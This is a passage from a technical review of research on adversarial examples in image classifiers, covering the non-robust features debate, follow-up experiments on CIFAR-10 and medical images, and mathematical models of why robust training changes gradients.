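"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, in case years of research on the usual test images had inflated the results. Accuracy was 55% for networks trained with random targets and 44% for those trained with fixed targets.

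These results are hard to explain if adversarial examples only exploit flaws in one network. If a network gave a large weight to a pattern unrelated to the classes of real photographs, an attacker could fool it by adding or removing a little of that pattern. But a second network trained on those attacked images would learn to look for a pattern that is useless on real photographs, and its test accuracy would be no better than chance.

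### The link to attack transfer

Ilyas and colleagues also tested their proposal that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on a fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50. The designs that did best on ordinary test images after this training were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when the networks had standard training instead.

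Five designs are a small sample, and a design that resembles a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for some other reason. Still, the result fits the theory, and one of the paper's critics later ran a much sharper test of the same link.

Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that if a standard network relies on patterns people can't see, any method that makes its explanations look clean must omit some of what the network uses. They argued that explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the network is trained differently. They also analyzed a simplified case with two Gaussian distributions, in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that suits the data.

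### Leakage of robust features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, several with new experiments. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

The perturbations might have contained faint traces of *robust* features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. Its ten features are simple enough that their robustness can be proved. Using only those features, Goh trained a new linear classifier on each altered dataset and tested it on ordinary images. Accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target set.

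So some of the success with random targets comes from robust features. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, robust features account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. The share could be larger, because a deep network might find robust features that a linear one misses.

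In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues show how the leak works. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. The feature is robust, since a shift of 0.1 can't reverse its sign. With random labels, its average is 0 for both labels before the attack. Afterwards, the average is +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", and a network can learn from that small difference.

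With fixed targets this can't happen, because the images labelled "dog" are all cats, and the feature only falls from +1 to +0.9. A classifier that relies on the feature therefore learns to label cats as dogs, which is why Goh's classifier did worse than chance. Engstrom and colleagues say this problem was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set. Goh agrees that most of the accuracy on that set plausibly comes from non-robust features.

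### A gap in the definition

Goh also found that the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature includes some features whose usefulness comes entirely from a robust part. Mixing a useful robust feature with a large amount of a useless, easily perturbed one produces such a feature. The mixture meets the definition because it still predicts the label somewhat and an attacker can reverse it through the useless part. Goh contrasts this with the kind of feature the theory is meant to describe, which combines many weak, fragile signals into one good predictor. Goh built examples of both kinds for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10.

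Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but reply that mixtures cannot explain the result of the fixed-target experiment. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the new labels would learn to associate it with the wrong class and would fail on ordinary images. The networks did not fail, so the perturbations must have changed something useful in its own right. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, and Goh describes finding a definition that separates mixtures from features useful in their own right as an open problem.

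Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same values on all real data and differs only on perturbed inputs. Every dataset therefore has useful non-robust features in the formal sense, and whether they matter depends on which functions a classifier can learn. This objection doesn't affect the experimental results, but it means we can't conclude from the formal definition alone that non-robust features are a property of the data.

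### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main experiment was to build adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. The attack uses ten extra networks with the same design and training data as the network under attack but different random starting weights. Each PGD step lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct class).

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ on the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them.

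| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The next step was to repeat the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of examples. The table shows how often the newly trained network gave ordinary CIFAR-10 test images the correct label and how often it gave them the shifted label.

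| Attack used to make the training set | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When trained on adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks, the new network learned the visible content and classified cats as deer. So a network can be vulnerable to perturbations that contain no useful information about the classes. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that "bugs are abundant as well."

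The paper's title had led many readers to think it denied this. Engstrom and colleagues explain that their actual claim is that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use fragile features that help them classify. They did not mean to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the examples come purely from the dataset, since perhaps only some network designs learn its non-robust features.

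They also point out that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the examples that do not transfer are also the ones that teach a new network nothing. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their graph of the five network designs, it fell on the same trend line.

Nakkiran also suspected that PGD perturbations contain useful features only as a by-product, much as pushing a photograph of a dog towards "plane" might make it slightly bluer. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a small by-product would not have outweighed the visible content, whereas the perturbations in their experiment did so by 43.7% to 16.2%. That reply depends on the settings, because in Nakkiran's replication with ordinary L∞ attacks, the visible content outweighed the perturbations by 40.4% to 23.7%. The networks still learned something real from the perturbations, since a network that used only the visible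 content would get almost no correct labels. But the finding that networks *prefer* non-robust features is less secure than the finding that they can learn from them.

Nakkiran's addendum applies the fixed-target result to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training images. By symmetry, an attacker could leave every label correct, add faint perturbations towards the next class, and make the trained network predict the previous class. Based on the paper's CIFAR-10 figure, this would happen 43.7% of the time, with the network classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer. Nakkiran deduced this from the published result and did not run a separate experiment.

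### Vulnerability without non-robust features

Nakkiran also made a task whose data has no fragile directions. The images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can tell the two apart perfectly even when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.9.

After a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels after that, it had to give different answers for nearly identical images, which made it sensitive to tiny changes.

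This shows that overfitting alone can make a network vulnerable. Engstrom and colleagues accept the example but note that the same network is not vulnerable when it has no wrong labels to train on or when it does not overfit, so the data plays a part here too. The task is also far simpler than classifying photographs, so it gives little evidence of how much of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability comes from overfitting.

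### Learning from wrong labels without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, asked whether the perturbations were necessary. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

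In another version, Wallace trained a network to read MNIST digits and had it label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as digits, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels correctly classified 91.0% of MNIST test digits, or 94.5% if the clothing images were first adjusted to match the average brightness and contrast of MNIST.

Wallace explains the results as distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. The labels come from a trained network, so even the wrong ones carry information about that network. If it labels a horse on grass as a "frog", the label shows that it associates green with frogs, and that association is often right. On this view, the experiments with adversarial examples are one case of a more general effect.

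Engstrom and colleagues answer that this is close to their own theory. They argue that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, since the experiments also work between different architectures. It must be learning features, and those features would not help on real photographs unless they were useful there. In response, they also cite a result from another critic, Nakkiran. His adversarial examples, like ordinary ones, carry labels that match the attacked network's outputs. A network trained on them still does not recover the first network's behaviour, so matching labels are not always enough to transfer that behaviour.

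Wallace's results narrow what the fixed-target experiment proves. A network trained on wrong labels can succeed on ordinary images by learning visible features such as green grass, so its success alone is not evidence of invisible patterns. The case for non-robust features also depends on the perturbations being small and the visible content being misleading. Nobody in the exchange disputes that networks can classify images using patterns that people overlook. Engstrom and colleagues mention another comment reporting that networks learned to classify images from their finest, high-frequency detail alone, with no attack involved.

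### Training without labels

All these experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. In self-supervised learning, it gets images without labels and learns a representation from some other task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help in both settings. They compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods:

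- contrastive learning, where the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image
- masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion models, where it removes noise from an image.

They trained networks with each method on robust and non-robust datasets built like the 2019 ones. For the self-supervised networks, they then trained a linear classifier on the finished representation. Relative usefulness is the resulting accuracy divided by the same method's accuracy with the original images. Their final score, called cross-paradigm relative usefulness, is the lowest of the four ratios.

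On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the non-robust dataset gave a ratio of 0.645 with supervised learning and 0.141 with a diffusion model. The robust dataset gave 0.880 with supervised learning and 0.861 with a diffusion model.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised network and a contrastive one of the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, rather like backdoors, which are meaningless patterns planted in the training data to trigger a chosen label.

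The comparison with backdoors goes too far, because a backdoor pattern predicts the label only in images where someone put it, while the 2019 networks recognised unaltered photographs. Self-supervised methods might also do badly on the non-robust dataset for a simpler reason. Its images look like one thing and have the label of another. Training without labels gives a network little incentive to represent the faint pattern that matches the label, and contrastive learning discourages it, because random cropping and colour changes tend to destroy fine detail.

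The disagreement is partly about what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label in the data, and the self-supervised results don't contradict that. Li and colleagues count a feature as useful only if many kinds of learning would pick it up, and non-robust features fail that test. Their transfer results do, however, limit the 2019 explanation, because they suggest that networks share non-robust features only when they learn in similar ways.

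Li and colleagues also evaluated the robust dataset with AutoAttack, a more severe test than PGD. With an L2 budget of 0.5, supervised training gave a robust accuracy of about 19%, close to the 21.9% that the 2019 paper reported for PGD. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, on a dataset built from an L∞-robust network, robust accuracy fell to 3.5% with supervised learning and 0.2% with contrastive learning. They take this as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone.

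### Sorting bugs from features

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist but not how common each is in practice. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes features of the data, the other four should also respond to it. If it exploits a quirk of one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug, the others should hardly react.

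Their score compares the average output F of the four networks on the original image x and on the adversarial image x′:

score = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / average JS between two ordinary images from the same two classes.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is near 1 when the four networks' outputs change as much as they would between, say, a real cat and a real deer, and near 0 when the outputs barely change.

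To check the score, Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This suggests the two kinds of example work differently, and that bugs occupy small, unstable regions around an image.

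They then ran targeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and scored the successful attacks. One of the networks was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much.

| Network | L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
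| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For a standard network, bugs are common when the perturbation budget is tiny but almost disappear at the usual budget of 8/255, where nearly every successful attack changes features that the other networks also use. Sharpness-aware training reduces the share of bugs but does not make the features more robust. The average L2 change needed to alter the features was 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network.

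The score is itself based on transfer, so it can't be independent evidence that transfer comes from shared features. The four comparison networks also have the same design and training method as the one under attack, so a quirk of that design would count as a feature of the data. Since attacks transfer poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, a more varied group might give quite different scores. Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to lie between the two extremes.

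### Why the robust dataset gives limited robustness

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the 2019 experiments. Training on random targets gave 62.0% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, close to the original 63.3%. Training on fixed targets gave 33.4%, compared with the original 43.7%. When they rebuilt the fixed-target set with examples like Nakkiran's, accuracy fell to 7.8%.

A network given standard training on the robust dataset reached 84.5% clean accuracy. Under attack at a budget of 3/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. The 2019 paper had tested only small L2 budgets, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that the protection almost disappears at 8/255, the budget most researchers use.

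The scores don't support the explanation that the robust dataset teaches robust features but leaves the network open to bugs. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on this network scored below 0.10, so most of them changed features that similarly trained networks shared. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from data meant to exclude them.

As a further check, Crawford and colleagues used the new network to build a second-generation robust dataset with the same inversion procedure. Its images looked like the random starting images rather than the images whose labels they carried, as also happens when a standard network guides the search.

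Their explanation is that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. An image altered to contain a recognisable dog also contains the fine textures that go with dogs, and a network trained in the standard way can learn those textures. If this is right, no dataset can force a network to rely on robust features, because the features it learns depend both on what the images contain and on how it processes them. That makes the 2019 robust dataset weaker evidence that vulnerability is a property of the data, though it doesn't affect the results with wrong labels.

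### Medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. They used perturbations with an L∞ norm of at most 4/255 and reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate.

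Networks trained only on the perturbed and relabelled images scored well above chance on all five tasks. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, they reached 59.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, they reached 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features, as Goh found for CIFAR-10. This is less of a concern for the pneumonia result because the task has only two classes. If every image received a wrong label, healthy chests were always labeled "pneumonia" and chests with pneumonia were always labeled "healthy", which is equivalent to the stricter fixed-target test.

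Mouton and colleagues also trained robust networks on the original images to see how a network performs when it mostly avoids non-robust features. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OctMNIST, a dataset of retinal scans. The drop across the five tasks ranged from 2 to 12 points.

The order reversed on test images degraded with blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The standard network's balanced accuracy on these images was 24.9% for PathMNIST and 27.7% for OctMNIST, while the robust network's was 45.8% and 60.9%. The robust network did better on every task except pneumonia. The networks trained only on non-robust features generally lost about as much accuracy as the standard ones, which supports the view that the standard networks relied on fragile patterns.

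For a hospital, the choice would therefore depend on how closely future images match the training data. The evidence for that trade-off comes only from 32-by-32-pixel images and one convolutional design. The degradations were also artificial, whereas a real change might come from a different scanner or group of patients. None of the standard networks had trained on blurred or noisy images, and training on them might have closed some of the gap without adversarial training.

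## Mathematical models of why robust training changes gradients

The altered datasets showed that standard networks learn fragile patterns, but not why adversarial training makes gradients look meaningful. To study that, researchers have simplified the data or the network enough to work out mathematically what training does.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed two classes of points, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. One class has its centre at μ and the other at −μ. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. Standard training looks for the μ and Σ that make the training points most probable, which leads to the classifier

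sign( x · Σ⁻¹μ ).

The classifier is linear, so its input gradient points along the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ for every x. If the coordinates vary independently, each weight is the centre's coordinate divided by that coordinate's variance. A coordinate can therefore get a large weight even when the two centres are close together along it, if the points vary little in that direction.

The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. A change's effect on the classifier depends on its size relative to the data's spread in that direction, but an L2 constraint limits the attacker's step size equally in all directions. A step of a given L2 size therefore does the most damage along low-variance directions.

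To quantify this, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a penalty of weight C on the size of the change. They proved that the attack then raises the average loss by

tr[ ( I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d,

where d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when every direction has the same variance. With C = 200 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the formula gives an increase of 3.01. Two equal variances with the same total would give 0.04.

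Robust training finds the same μ but a different covariance:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ).

When there is no attacker, 1/λ is zero and Σ + (1/λ)I reduces to Σ. As the attacker's budget grows, 1/λ grows too. The term (1/λ)I adds the same amount to every variance, so it increases the smallest variances by the largest proportion. The robust classifier therefore treats low-variance directions as less reliable than they are.

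Suppose μ = (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The first coordinate could represent a visible but variable feature, such as the shape of an animal's ears, and the second a faint but very consistent texture. Setting 1/λ to 0.25 corresponds to perturbations with a typical length of about 0.5.

| | Standard | Robust (1/λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variances | 1 and 0.01 | 1.46 and 0.31 |
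| Weights | 1 and 20 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Distance from class centre to boundary | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Cosine between gradient and μ | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.5 | 1% | 69% |

The robust boundary is more than three times as far from the class centres as the standard one, and the gradient now points mostly along the line between those centres. Clean accuracy falls by 10.5 points because the faint texture was better evidence than the ear shape. Texture alone would classify 97.7% of points correctly, compared with 84.1% for ear shape alone.

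Ilyas and colleagues also proved that robust training improves the worst-case alignment between the gradient and μ, which occurs when the class centres are positioned to make the alignment as poor as possible. The cosine in that case is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest. In the example, robust training lowers κ from 100 to 4.8, which raises the worst-case cosine from 0.20 to 0.76.

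These results assume Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and the formula for Σᵣ is proven only for budgets below some threshold. The budget limits the average perturbation rather than each one, which matters in two dimensions but makes little difference in high dimensions. The attacker tries to make a point improbable for its own class by pushing it away from that class's centre, which is not always towards the other class.

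The direction μ only roughly represents what people find meaningful, since for photographs it would be the difference between two blurry average images. Ilyas and colleagues illustrated the theorems with points in a plane and did not test them on image networks. Robustness also doesn't always require a loss of accuracy. They describe another simple dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training finds an accurate but fragile one.

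### Off-manifold robustness

A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so one line between class centres can't describe it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the data manifold, the small part of input space that contains realistic inputs. From any photograph, a few directions of change lead to other realistic images, and the rest lead off the manifold.

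Their definition adds small random noise u to an image x and separates out u_off, the part of the noise that points off the manifold. If f is the network's output for one class, the network is ρ-off-manifold robust at x when

E[ ( f(x + u_off) − f(x) )² ] / E[ ( f(x + u) − f(x) )² ] ≤ ρ.

A small ρ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in the output. For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is close to ∇f(x) · u. Putting this into both averages turns the ratio into

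‖ off-manifold part of ∇f(x) ‖² / ‖ ∇f(x) ‖².

A network is insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. If the manifold had 20 dimensions out of CIFAR-10's 3,072, about 99.3% of a random gradient's squared length would come from components off the manifold.

The theorem connects two descriptions of the same property but doesn't explain why a network would have it. To explain that, Srinivas and colleagues analyze the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible, which computes each class's probability from the true distributions of images. Those distributions cover only the manifold, so the analysis adds slight noise to make them cover the whole space.

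One model divides each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. In a task with cats and dogs in random settings, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Changing the background affects the probability of both classes equally, so its effect cancels out. The Bayes-optimal gradient therefore lies on the signal manifold, the part of the data manifold that concerns the animal. Not every task has such a division, because with a thousand varied classes, the background usually gives some information about the class.

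The rest of this account is hypothesis. Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients look meaningful exactly when they lie on the signal manifold, and that robust training brings them close to it. They argue that robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction. The ordinary loss counteracts this only along the manifold, because the network has to respond to differences between real images, so nothing preserves sensitivity off the manifold. The argument holds exactly for linear models with a penalty on large weights, because the weights end up as a combination of the training examples, but they have no proof for deep networks.

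They tested the idea on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the gradient's size, with randomized smoothing and with adversarial training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them, gave an estimate of the manifold. As a reference for the gradients, they used a diffusion model's estimate of the direction that makes an image more probable for its class. LPIPS, a measure of similarity that matches human judgements of images well, compared the two. All three training methods went through the same regimes as the strength increased:

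- Weak robustness: the network is accurate but still responds strongly to off-manifold changes, and its gradients look like noise.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and its gradients are most similar to the diffusion model's.
- Excessive robustness: the network also stops responding to on-manifold changes. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less similar to the reference.

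On a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, similarity also rose and then fell. These results quantify a property that Ganz and colleagues had called purely qualitative. They may also explain why the smallest of three training budgets worked best when Aggarwal and colleagues used networks to locate birds.

The diffusion model's direction covers the whole image, including the background, so the comparison supports a link to the data manifold more than the narrower claim about the signal. Srinivas and colleagues tested the narrower claim on MNIST digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

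### Explanations that need no manifold

Lunk and colleagues assume that the data has some density everywhere in the region under study. Their proof covers two-layer networks with two classes, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited neurons and a maximum perturbation size that shrinks to zero. It shows that an objective closely related to adversarial training leads to a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate classifiers, has the lowest combined score for average gradient size and network complexity. For L∞ attacks, gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is why the saliency maps are sparse.

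The choice matters only if there is more than one best classifier. With cross-entropy loss and data covering the whole input space, there is just one, and standard training would reach it in the same limit. The theorem is therefore most informative about other losses and about regions where both labels are equally likely. Lunk and colleagues tested their objective on CIFAR-10, where it gave results very similar to those of adversarial training.

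Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, consider training examples so far apart that a network can fit each one separately. They limit the size of the gradients and offsets at these examples and prove that, in the classifier with the lowest loss, the gradient of every class score at each example is a multiple of the example itself. This classifier is also the most robust near those examples, excluding trivial solutions that ignore the input.

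Such a gradient would look like a picture because it would be a copy of the input. But following it would only make the photograph stronger or fainter, so this explanation can't account for how following a robust network's gradient turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog. In experiments by Walker and colleagues, data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, weakened the alignment between gradient and input on MNIST. The explanation probably fits large image datasets less well than small datasets or tables of unrelated measurements.

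### Feature purification

These accounts describe the classifier that training arrives at. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, follow the weights of individual neurons during training. In their model, an input is

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of M are d perpendicular directions that form a dictionary of features. The entries of z give the amount of each feature, and only about k of them are nonzero, with k much smaller than d. The last term, ξ, is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights of about equal size.

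Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after standard training, many neurons in a two-layer network have weights close to

(one feature Mⱼ) + (a number of order k/d) × (a weighted sum of all the other features).

The second part is called a dense mixture. An ordinary input contains few features, so it hardly affects the mixture. A perturbation that adds a tiny amount of every feature affects it roughly √d times as strongly as an ordinary input of the same length, or about 100 times if d is 10,000.

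The mixture of features builds up in the weights because each training step moves them in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and that direction contains a little of every feature. Standard training does little to remove the mixture because it hardly changes the output on ordinary inputs. Adversarial examples activate the mixture, so training on them removes it. The input gradient is a sum of the weights of the active neurons, so without the mixture it should consist mainly of recognisable features.

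In this model, standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. The same perturbation direction fools every network trained this way, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks. Further training against a one-step attack gives nearly perfect robust accuracy against every L2 perturbation of the same size and changes the weights only slightly. Linear classifiers can't achieve this robustness because, unlike neurons with a threshold, they can't ignore weak signals. The model has a separate dimension for every feature, so the mixtures don't come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

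The proof assumes sparse data and a simplified network whose output weights are fixed and whose thresholds rise on a schedule. Some of its predictions held for AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, and adversarial perturbations looked more like real images afterwards. The first-layer features of a robust AlexNet could also reconstruct images using about 4% of them at a time.

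The similarity of the weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because adversarial training started from the finished standard network and the weights were likely to stay fairly close. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this starting point because they could not match up neurons between networks trained separately. Adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of real networks, which the theory does not predict. In the ResNet-34 results, the standard networks had over 80% clean accuracy and the robust ones had over 65%.

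### Exponential misalignment

The theories above mostly concern gradients at or near realistic inputs. Salvatore and colleagues look at every possible image that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like noise. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of values in an image and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to the class. They sample this set by taking gradient steps from random noise, and estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

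(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the samples' variances along their main directions of variation. It equals D if all the variances are equal, and for the variances of 1 and 0.01 in the Gaussian example it is only 1.02. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It comes out too low in high dimensions, so for networks it is a lower bound.

| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
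|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
| CLIP, which matches images to text | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the difference between networks and people exponential misalignment because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension. For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

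Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions. Samples looked like real objects only when the dimension was especially low. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios between 80 and 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and every sample looked like noise. A network can therefore be fairly robust and still be highly confident in meaningless images.

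Salvatore and colleagues infer that adversarial examples exist because a standard network's region for each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They support this with a simplified model in which the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a few to all 3,072, the average squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest perturbation allowed by the usual 8/255 budget. In trained networks, however, the measured distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose.

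They conclude that networks can't become fully robust without a large reduction in dimension. The evidence is correlational, since nobody trained a network to have a lower dimension and then tested its robustness. The estimates also describe how evenly the samples spread out, rather than the true dimension. If a network's output changes smoothly and an image passes the 0.9 threshold, so does every image close enough to it, in all 3,072 directions. The true dimension is therefore 3,072 for robust and standard networks alike.

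That spread depends on the search, which starts from random noise that varies almost equally in all directions. A standard network becomes confident after only a tiny change, so the samples stay close to their starting noise and their participation ratio stays near 3,072. With a robust network, the search has to move further, and the samples become more alike. High dimension and short distance may therefore both measure the same fragility, rather than one causing the other.

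The threshold also excludes many ordinary photographs from the set, because robust networks usually assign only 60–70% probability to CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. For CLIP, the threshold was an image-text similarity of 0.6, while real photographs typically score about 0.3 with simple descriptions.

### Where the accounts disagree

Feature purification and the Gaussian model make different predictions about how much robust training lowers clean accuracy. In feature purification, the dense mixtures that a network loses contribute almost nothing to clean accuracy, so it barely falls. In the Gaussian model, the fragile coordinate is the best evidence available, so relying on it less reduces accuracy. The off-manifold account predicts that accuracy will fall little at small perturbation budgets and much more at larger ones. This fits the CIFAR-10 networks of Aggarwal and colleagues,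 whose clean accuracy didn't fall until the training budget passed 2/255. But the dataset experiments with wrong labels support the Gaussian model, since networks trained on fragile patterns could classify ordinary photographs.

Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers estimate the manifold. A pattern that helps to classify real photographs must vary between them, so it belongs to the manifold even if the variation is tiny. But an autoencoder that can store only a few features tends to keep large variations and drop small ones. In the Gaussian example, an autoencoder that stores a single number would keep the ear shape and discard the texture, although the texture predicts the class better. In measuring off-manifold sensitivity, Srinivas and colleagues could therefore have included sensitivity to the useful non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, since their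 experiments don't separate the two.

Salvatore and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with the off-manifold account. They compared the main directions of variation in a network's samples with those in real photographs, and even for the most robust networks the match was barely better than chance. But these samples came from searches that began with noise, while Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients at real photographs. A network could respond sensibly near photographs and still assign high confidence to meaningless images elsewhere.

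## Toy networks and sparse autoencoders: the superposition explanation

Allen-Zhu and Li's model leaves out superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them partly overlapping directions. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally. Elhage and colleagues first linked it to adversarial examples in 2022, using very small networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended those experiments and argued that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples.

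### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. For an image with three features, it adds three arrows, one in each feature's direction, with lengths given by the features' strengths. Later layers read a feature back by measuring how far the sum extends along its direction.

If there are at least as many dimensions as features, all the directions can be at right angles and each reading depends on one feature only. Otherwise some directions overlap, and the reading for feature j is

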